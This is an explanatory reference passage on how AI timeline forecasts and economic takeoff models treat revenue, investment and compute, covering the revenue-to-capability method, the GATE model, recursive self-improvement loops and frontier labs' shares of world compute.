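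In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned that idea into a forecasting method. The milestone they want to date is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a curve that relates the leading lab's annualized revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.
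2. Guess how much revenue the leading lab will have when it first has an Automated Coder.
3. Use the curve to find the ECI score that corresponds to this revenue.
4. Project when models will reach that score.

The fitted curve is exponential:

revenue = current revenue × k^((ECI − current ECI) / 15)

Here k is the factor by which revenue grows for every 15 points of ECI. In past data, it is 10. The frontier score was 161 in August and rising by 15 points a year, so k is also the factor by which revenue grows each year. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow soon and use five to seven times a year as their median.

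Because the curve ties revenue to capability rather than to the date, it can reflect a slowdown in data-center construction. Suppose k is 6 and the Automated Coder corresponds to ten times the leading lab's current revenue. If ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue grows sixfold each year and reaches that level in about 15 months. If a shortage of new data centers halved ECI growth, revenue would grow by a factor of only about 2.4 a year (the square root of 6), and reaching the same level would take about 31 months.

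In the forecast, however, more capable AI brings in more revenue, but disappointing revenue does not reduce the compute that labs can buy. A year of poor sales would push the forecast back because it would suggest that AI was less useful than expected, but the assumed supply of chips would stay the same. Lifland and colleagues also state that their dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. They give government intervention as an example of what this excludes, and a refusal by investors to keep paying would presumably count too.

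Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that revenue can be a misleading sign of capability, because it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a lab devotes to inference. A lab under financial pressure might move chips from experiments to paying customers. Its revenue would then rise while its research slowed, and the fitted curve would give an earlier date for the Automated Coder when the date should be later. Partly for such reasons, they give more weight to "coding uplift", an estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo found it striking that the revenue, uplift and time-horizon methods gave him nearly the same date. This is fairly weak confirmation, since he chose the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

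*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows quickly enough to justify the cost, so it treats revenue as an especially important measure of AI capabilities. If the revenue from larger models turned out to be bounded, the frontier labs' lead in compute over cheaper competitors might start to shrink.

### Does the chance of AGI fall after 2030?

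If compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace, AGI may be most likely to arrive while the growth lasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, both argued this in 2025, and Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024. They conclude that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year falls after about 2030, though it could still be likely to arrive eventually.

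The argument depends on three premises. The first is that growing compute has driven much of recent AI progress. The second is that this growth cannot continue past the end of the decade, because training runs would need too many chips, too much power and too large a share of world output. The third is that better algorithms cannot make up for slower compute growth, since researchers tend to find the easier improvements first and need compute to test new ones.

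Epoch AI's numbers suggest that growth in training compute would have to slow even if funding holds up. *AI in 2030* puts a frontier training run at about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is running. By 2030, training runs would grow 1,000-fold, but capacity, growing 2.3 times a year, would grow only 64-fold. One run would then use about 39% of the total if it lasted as long as today's. At the same growth rates, it would need about 68% in 2031 and more than the total in 2032. By then, training compute could grow only as fast as total capacity, unless construction sped up. Clusters would also become extremely expensive. The price of the hardware in a leading cluster has been growing 1.9 times a year. At that rate, it would rise from $200 billion in 2030 to about $5 trillion in 2035, close to 5% of the world's current annual output.

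If spending on compute stops growing, how far the yearly chance of AGI falls depends mostly on algorithmic progress. For example, a forecaster might assign a 10% chance of AGI to each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold and the yearly chance is about 11%. If spending then stops growing, chips improve 30% a year and algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 3.9-fold and the yearly chance drops to about 6%. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5-fold a year, the chance is about 3%.

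The same calculation works for years other than 2030. If investors stopped funding growth in 2028, the drop would come two years earlier, and this is the main way the revenue gap affects the argument.

Critics of the argument can reply that the limit on spending depends on what AI can do. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that if AI could substitute for them, it would make economic sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that. In the economic model GATE, optimal investment reaches a double-digit percentage of world output. This is a good reply to anyone who treats 1% of GDP as a fixed limit. But spending on that scale requires AI that already does much of the economy's work, or investors who are confident that it soon will. If AI were still well short of that in 2030, the old limits would probably apply.

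A more direct challenge is that AI systems that do research might speed up algorithmic progress enough to offset slower growth in compute. In November 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that the company's AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute. It derives that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, and in one case a compute slowdown delays a milestone by seven years. The model assumes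 from the start that a software-only intelligence explosion cannot happen, so it cannot settle whether one is possible.

The argument also matters much less if AGI is very close. After the METR report, Kokotajlo said that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. On that timeline, a revenue shortfall would have little time to slow compute growth, because labs would mostly rely on data centers that companies have already paid for or started building.

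Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes these dates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. If he is right, AGI is more likely to still be some way off when money becomes a constraint. His finding would also weaken the AI Futures revenue method, because customers pay for real work, and higher benchmark scores would eventually bring in less extra revenue.

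### The assumptions side by side

| Forecast | Spending assumption | Role of revenue | Stated sensitivity to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 (Lohn and Musser) | Cost ends the 3.4-month doubling of compute within two to three years | None | Cheaper chips delay the point where cost passes US GDP by less than a year |
| Biological anchors, 2020 (Cotra) | Doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of GDP | None | At the limit, spending grows only with GDP |
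| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 (Aschenbrenner) | Clusters grow to a trillion dollars around 2030 | Helps justify each larger cluster | Progress slows if AGI does not arrive before the scale-up ends |
| *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, 2024 (Epoch AI) | Developers are willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars | A sign that could persuade investors | Outside its scope |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 (Epoch AI) | About $200 billion for the largest cluster in 2030 | Threefold yearly growth justifies the investment | Investment is the largest uncertainty; no delay calculated |
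| AI 2027, 2025 (Dean) | $1 trillion a year on AI data centers by 2027 | Covers the leading lab's compute and affects who gets chips | None for a funding shortfall |
| AI Futures update, 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Compute follows a separate projection | Evidence of capability | Slower data-center growth delays milestones; weak revenue does not reduce compute |
| Falling chance after 2030, 2025 (Patel, Todd) | Growth cannot outlast the decade | Little direct role | The yearly chance of AGI falls when growth in compute slows |

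## How do economic models of AI takeoff make investment respond to returns?

Most of these forecasts take the growth of AI spending as given. Economic models of AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress and economic growth speed up sharply, try to derive that growth from what AI earns or what investors expect it to earn, an approach economists call endogenous investment. In these models, the strength of the feedback loop between revenue, compute and better AI depends mainly on how much revenue extra compute brings in.

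### A minimal version of the loop

The following version is this reference's own illustration, not a published model. It assumes that revenue is proportional to effective compute raised to the power e, and that companies spend a fixed share of revenue on compute. If e is 0.5, for example, quadrupling effective compute doubles revenue.

Let g, a and h be the yearly log growth rates (the natural logarithm of the growth factor) of revenue, algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. Because the share is fixed, compute purchases grow at rate g + h. Better algorithms add a, so effective compute grows at a + h + g, and revenue grows at e times that rate:

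g = e(a + h + g)

Solving for g gives:

g = e(a + h) / (1 − e)

If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 30%, then a = ln 3 and h = ln 1.3. A constant budget would buy 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. The table shows what happens when the budget grows with revenue.

| e | Revenue after a tenfold rise in effective compute | Yearly revenue growth | Yearly growth in compute purchased |
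|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.9-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 24-fold | 31-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times | About 200,000-fold | About 270,000-fold |

Growth rises so steeply because extra revenue buys compute, which raises revenue again. Better algorithms and chips first raise revenue at the rate e(a + h). Spending that revenue on compute adds e times this first effect, the next round adds e² times, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − e) times the first effect, which is double at e = 0.5 and ten times at e = 0.9.

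At e = 1, growth never settles at a steady rate. Suppose companies spend each year's revenue on the next year's compute, and revenue has just tripled. At e = 0.5, revenue grows 3.4-fold the next year, and annual growth eventually settles at 3.9-fold. At e = 1, revenue grows 12-fold the next year and 46-fold the year after. The growth factor continues to increase 3.9-fold each year until chips, power or customers' money runs out.

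Comparing past growth in revenue with past growth in effective compute gives a crude estimate of e. If a lab's effective compute grows twelvefold a year (fourfold from hardware, threefold from algorithms), revenue growth of threefold a year, roughly the labs' trend, implies an e of 0.44. Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025 implies 0.88, at which the formula gives revenue growth of more than 20,000-fold a year. The industry plainly can't grow that fast. Both estimates of e are probably too high, because revenue also rises as people find uses for existing models. A single lab can also grow by winning customers from its rivals.

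### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, replaces the fixed share with the choices of a hypothetical planner, who controls the whole economy and, in the default version, knows exactly how AI will develop. At each moment the planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, research on better chips, research on better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over all future years, with later years counting for less.

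The model has three modules. The AI development module converts investment into effective compute. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, whereas better chip designs help only new purchases. Wear and obsolescence remove about 30% of the compute stock each year. The automation module converts effective compute into the share of labor tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each task. The macroeconomic module combines human workers, digital workers and capital to produce output, which the planner can consume or reinvest.

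Adjustment costs prevent the planner from buying unlimited chips at today's price. Chip factories take roughly two years to build, and suppliers of specialized equipment can't expand overnight. *GATE* therefore makes each unit of compute more expensive the faster the stock grows. Relative to the normal price, the average cost is:

[(1 + z)^χ − 1] / (χz)

Here z is the year's purchases as a multiple of the existing stock, scaled by a parameter for how long expansion normally takes, and χ is greater than 2. With χ = 3 and an expansion time of one year, adding as much compute in a year as already exists would cost 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and adding three times the existing stock would cost seven times the normal price. These costs limit how fast the planner builds, but they depend on suppliers, not lenders.

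The return on compute comes from automation. In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase until AI can do every task. The "FLOP gap" is the number of tenfold increases between the threshold and full automation. If AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and the gap is six tenfold increases, each one automates another 15% of tasks. If the gap is three, each automates another 30%, so the same purchase of chips has a much larger payoff.

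The model also treats tasks as complements, so a large supply of digital accountants is worth less if the economy is short of builders. Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world economic growth can exceed 20% a year in the model once AI can do just 30% of tasks. They had expected these bottlenecks to slow growth more.

With returns that high, the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. Full automation would let AI generate much of the income that the world's workers now earn, so bringing it forward by even a few years can justify very large costs today.

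Potlogea and Ho then made the model more cautious in two ways. One change reduced the planner's perceived return on research to a tenth of its true level, because a company that discovers a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit. This change alone barely affected investment in 2025, probably because buying chips still looked as profitable as before. The other change made the planner uncertain whether AI could eventually do every task or would stop at 30% of tasks, with equal chances of each. Together, the changes reduced investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. That is still around $16 trillion, more than twenty times the 2026 capex guidance of the four largest spenders.

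Potlogea and Ho offer several other explanations for the mismatch. Investors may expect regulation to slow adoption, or governments to tax unusually high profits. They may doubt that AI can cheaply take over physical work, which needs robots. They may dislike risks they can't quantify, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy one another. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

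The model is poor evidence about whether $700 billion is too little, because it misses actual investment by a factor of twenty or more and its developers can't explain why. But the result does show that a revenue gap alone doesn't prove overinvestment. If full automation is achievable within a decade or so, spending far ahead of revenue could be sensible, because most of the payoff comes at the end.

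Whether it is achievable depends heavily on the automation curve, which has little evidence behind it. In a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of the model's default forecast for 2027, economic growth of 23%, at about one in a thousand. Potlogea and Ho also call that forecast extremely unlikely. Fradkin described the shape of the automation curve as more or less made up. Benzell objected that the model uses one number for how easily any task can replace any other, from trimming hedges to driving a bus, and that its 10% starting level of automation had no basis. *GATE* does give a method for setting that level, which is to choose the one at which the model's spending on compute matches actual spending. This sets where the curve starts but not its slope, which determines the return on further investment.

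The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and was much more positive. He expects its treatment of hardware and software progress to become a benchmark for other economic work on AI. His main concern was that the model fixes the degree to which human and AI labor complement each other, although AI that now helps experienced workers might later supervise or replace them. He also wanted the model to include investment "wedges", meaning taxes, subsidies or other forces that push actual investment away from the planner's choice. He thought these wedges could have large effects on timelines.

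Golub pointed out that a wedge can push investment up as well as down. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overinvest in the short run to improve their claim on later monopoly profits. This racing would make actual spending less sensitive to current revenue. Uncaptured benefits have the opposite effect, and *GATE* includes only those. Its cautious version may therefore be too cautious on this point, even though its investment figures are far too high overall.

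### Investors who notice late

*GATE*'s planner invests before the returns appear, whereas investors in Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff (Open Philanthropy, 2023) react to what AI can already do. Their spending grows at one rate until AI is useful enough for its economic value to be obvious, and then grows faster. Both rates are inputs to the model, so AI's usefulness determines when investment speeds up but not by how much.

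Davidson also introduced the FLOP gap that *GATE* uses, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much the jump matters. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to go from its first large economic effects to full automation. Suppose also that algorithms improve threefold a year, chips improve 30% a year, and training compute grows in line with total spending.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cross the gap |
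|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9-fold | 6.8 years |
| 70% | 6.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Threefold | 11.7-fold | 3.7 years |

A jump from 70% spending growth to threefold growth would save about 14 months. Most of the progress in this example comes from algorithms and better chips, which improve whether or not spending jumps. The result would depend more on investment if algorithmic progress slowed when labs had less compute for experiments.

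Much of the jump may also have already happened. Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year, and most investors already believe that AI might be valuable. In that case, the more pressing risk is a jump in the other direction, in which investors decide that they overestimated AI and spending growth slows. If spending stopped growing halfway across the gap, closing the second half would take 3.4 years instead of 2.4.

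### AI that speeds up AI research

A lab can also improve its models without earning more money if its current models help it find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this the core feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when it would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if labs hired no more researchers and bought no more compute.

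Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gain from more capable AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. If it is below 1, the improvements gradually shrink unless something else, such as more compute, keeps them going.

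Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of what labs put into research. They take both to be about threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure the capability gain with scores on the ECI benchmark index, which rise about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, giving an elasticity of 6.5. For the condition to hold, each extra ECI point must then raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

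The research gain is the hardest part to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the 15% threshold, the gain would have to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think the loop is getting stronger. They also think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

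The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. If research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would make the return lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

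The calibration also holds compute fixed, so it leaves out the effect of higher output on compute. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops, in which more capable AI raises output (either GDP or a single lab's revenue) and the added output funds more compute and data. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when the strengths of the loops sum to more than 1.

This changes what happens near the threshold. At 9% per ECI point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.59 (0.09 × 6.5). The strength of the money loop through training compute, e in the minimal version, is crudely estimated at 0.44. Together they come to 1.03, just above the threshold, before counting the extra compute that revenue buys for experiments. Both estimates are probably too high, and neither is good enough to show that AI progress is about to run away. But the sum suggests that revenue could matter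 a great deal while the core loop is fairly strong but not self-sustaining. A lab might then need its customers' money to turn a temporary burst of progress into a lasting acceleration.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found a similar interaction across the whole economy. In a simple simulation where AI fully automates software research but does only 5% of the work in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. This happens because research enables more research, and higher output pays for more of it. As in *GATE*, the timing is less informative than the mechanism, because real economies run into limits that the simulation omits.

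The core loop could also speed up without the money loop. AI may improve quickly at work that computers can check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at the less clear-cut work that most customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Labs' research would then speed up while the revenue gap stayed open, and investors might have to judge whether better research tools would eventually lead to better products.

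It is unclear how long the core loop could run without new money. Studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest that many past algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs. In an extreme case, an algorithm would be useless until a lab had enough compute to exploit it, and progress would stop soon after compute stopped growing. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well in smaller runs.

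### Lenders, competitors and defaults

None of these models includes a lender who can refuse to lend. *GATE* has no interest rates, prices or competing companies. Its planner pays for chips by reducing consumption, so the only limits on spending are the economy's output and how much people value consumption today. Cunningham and colleagues' economic loops assume that investment in compute rises in proportion to output, the same fixed share as in the minimal version. They acknowledge that investors fund most of the labs' spending based on their expectations, and they ask for data on how the labs' financing costs change as AI improves. Without such data, nobody can say how much extra money a better model would bring in.

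A credit limit is easy to add to the minimal version. If lenders withdraw and the share of revenue that companies can spend halves once, revenue growth dips and then recovers. For any value of e below 1, revenue ends up about six months behind where it would have been. This is because a dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before, so about six months of progress makes up for losing half the money.

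Larger cuts cause longer delays. The four largest spenders' capex is more than three and a half times yearly generative AI revenue. Reducing it to Bain's 25% of revenue would be nearly a fifteenfold cut and would put revenue about two years behind. The delay would probably be longer, because this estimate assumes that algorithms would still improve threefold a year while labs had far less compute for experiments. A continuing fall in the share of revenue invested is much worse than a single cut. If the share halved every year and e were 0.5, revenue would grow about twofold a year instead of 3.9-fold.

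Such cuts are more likely when revenue disappoints, because lenders become nervous. Suppose revenue doubles when investors expected it to quadruple, and they halve the share of revenue that companies can spend. The budget stays flat, so compute purchases grow only 30%, through improvements in chips. Revenue then grows more slowly the next year, which could worry investors further.

*GATE*'s uncertainty option can't reproduce this. The planner may start out doubtful, but AI eventually reaches full automation in every simulation, and the planner becomes more confident as the evidence arrives. The option therefore shows how doubt delays investment in a technology that works, but not what happens if AI stalls at 30% of tasks after companies have spent trillions of dollars expecting it to go further.

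Competition weakens the link between how useful AI is and how much companies earn from it. If several labs offer similar models, prices fall and users keep most of the gain. *GATE*'s planner counts users' gains as a return on investment, but a lender can't collect them. Cunningham and colleagues think AI companies' revenue is probably a small share of the value they create, and cite a study in which people valued chatbots at substantially more than the companies earned from them. In the minimal version, competition that reduced e from 0.5 to 0.3 would slow yearly revenue growth from 3.9-fold to 1.8-fold, even if each increase in compute improved the models just as much. Revenue growth could instead speed up if weaker labs dropped out and the remaining ones raised prices.

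Debt makes a revenue shortfall cut compute spending by a larger percentage than it cuts revenue. Suppose a lab expects $50 billion of revenue, owes $25 billion in rent and interest, and plans to spend the remaining $25 billion on new compute, ignoring other costs. If revenue is $10 billion (20%) below expectations, the money for new compute falls by 40%. If revenue falls below $25 billion, the lab has to find new investors or default. A default could also make lenders more cautious about other AI companies, including those that still pay on time. The models have no such threshold, because investment set as a fixed share of revenue falls only in proportion to revenue, and *GATE*'s planner has no debts or other fixed payments.

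## How much of AI capital spending goes to frontier training?

*GATE* treats AI compute as a single stock, so in it, less investment in chips always slows progress. But most of the world's AI chips rank posts and advertisements, generate images, run smaller companies' models and answer customers' requests, rather than develop frontier models. Renting the chips for one frontier training run costs well under 1% of a year's AI capex. Industry-wide capex could therefore fall without shrinking frontier training, at least for a while. How long depends on how much of the world's compute the labs already use.

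### The labs' shares of world compute

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet running, because they take time to assemble and install. If that takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. Evidence on the delay is thin. In early 2025, CoreWeave reported that it took about three months, and later that year it reported "within weeks", but overheating delayed many Blackwell installations for months.

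OpenAI's share is the best documented, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converted power into chips by assuming that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was then selling. This gives about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of operational compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the figure against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and gets 1.64 million. Power and spending are largely separate evidence, so the agreement is reassuring, though the two methods differ by about 30% for the end of 2024.

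The combined 15% to 20% share for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's May estimates, which put the top five developers' combined share at under half. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a range for each lab. The last column below divides each lab's median by 16 million.

| Lab | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of operational compute |
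|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million total. If only 12 million were operational, the share would be 51%, but a longer delay would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running, which lowers the share to roughly 47%, still narrowly under half. OpenAI and Anthropic together have 18% of 16 million or 24% of 12 million, so the upper end of the May range looks slightly low if installation is slow.

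The estimates for the other labs involve more guesswork. The one for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, perhaps because it expanded late in the year or rented cheaper chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so DeepMind's share of the company's total could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta discloses even less about how it divides chips between its lab and its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that users see.

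### Inside a lab

Most of a lab's research and development (R&D) compute doesn't go to the training runs that produce its released models. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs for models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 cost about $480 million, which is 9.6% of R&D compute and 7% of all compute. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, trial runs, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

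The $5 billion figure for R&D compute rests partly on an assumption. OpenAI recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the amount. If the period was three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would be 8%.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, which had to publish their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run from its size:

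cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from a single video model whose size is uncertain. The sample is small, with three companies and only one at the frontier, but the result probably holds for other frontier labs because they have to test many ideas that followers can copy.

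Inference is taking a growing share of compute spending. R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The company's total compute spending grew 2.4-fold, but the R&D part grew only about 1.6-fold, from $5 billion to roughly $8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40.

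Labs also choose how much of their R&D budget to spend on the final training run. OpenAI made its final run for GPT-5 smaller than the one for GPT-4.5 while its R&D budget was rising, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A lab with a frozen budget could make its next run several times larger by cutting experiments, but it would then know less about which methods work at that scale.

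### One training run as a share of capex

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024. Epoch AI's inputs are 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the five hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on capex in 2026. Working backward at 70% growth a year gives about $453 billion for 2025 and $266 billion for 2024. The 2024 figure is close to Dean's $270 billion for worldwide spending on AI data centers that year. GPT-4.5's training run therefore cost about 0.15% of 2024 capex. With all three inputs at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, or 0.45%.

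Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same calculation, training it on H100 chips at 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $940 million.

| Training run | Estimated cost | Hyperscaler capex that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2024) | $390 million | $266 billion | 0.15% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $940 million | $453 billion | 0.2% |
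| Typical frontier run (2026), from the *International AI Safety Report* | $500 million | $770 billion | 0.06% |

Halving the utilization for Grok 4 would double its share to 0.4%, which is still tiny.

These shares understate what training costs the owner of the chips, because rent covers only a few months of a chip that works for years, while the owner pays for all of it up front. GPT-4.5's 63,000 chips needed about 92 megawatts, including networking and other equipment. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building that capacity would cost $3.5 billion, or 1.3% of 2024 capex. Even Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known AI data center, cost about $35 billion. That is 4.5% of one year's capex at the 2026 level, and Amazon spread the spending over more than one year.

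Rent also understates how much a lab depends on capex. OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025 was 3.6% of hyperscaler capex, yet the company used about 11% of the world's operational compute. Capex pays for many years of use, and part of it isn't for AI. Some also goes toward capacity that isn't open yet, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Labs' share of compute is the better measure of how far they could grow without the rest of the industry.

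### How long the headroom lasts

Epoch AI's May article gives a simple example. Two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the total triples. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. If the total grows more slowly, the labs run out of room sooner.

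| Yearly growth in world compute | Years until the labs have 40% | Years until the labs have 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The second row is closest to recent growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The labs can therefore outgrow a slowing industry, but the slower it grows, the less time they have. All five labs together would have even less time, since they start from 38%.

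A lab's share of new compute matters more than its share of the total, because a fast-growing lab depends mostly on recently installed chips. During 2025, OpenAI added 78% of the compute it had at the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took about 22% of the compute added worldwide in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total grows 2.6-fold, they will need 34% of the additions in 2026, 53% in 2027, 81% in 2028, and more than the world adds in 2029.

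After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's, and total spending would have to roughly triple each year to keep up the fourfold pace. Slower growth would not stop progress, since labs could still train new models with the compute they had and buy better chips.

### Can the labs outbid everyone else?

Suppose industry spending stops growing in 2027. On the same assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would start the year with 11.7 million H100e, about 28% of the world's total. The world added 25.6 million in 2026, so flat spending on chips that are 30% better would add about 33 million. The two labs would need another 35 million to quadruple their compute, slightly more than the entire new supply. Doubling it would take 35% of the new supply, about the same share as in 2026. So the leading labs could probably still double their compute in a flat year, but they couldn't keep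 quadrupling it without also taking existing chips from other users.

They have begun to do that. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor. Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e that xAI had been using. The deal is good evidence that a lab with fast-growing revenue can obtain compute at short notice. It is weaker evidence that labs can displace the rest of the industry, because the compute came from another frontier lab and so didn't raise the five labs' combined share.

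Outbidding other buyers is also expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That is around $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 typical of long contracts in August 2025. The terms may differ, so scarcity may not explain the whole difference. But by May 2026, the price of a chip-hour had already risen about 30% since the start of the year, enough to cancel a year's improvement in price-performance if chips improve 30% a year.

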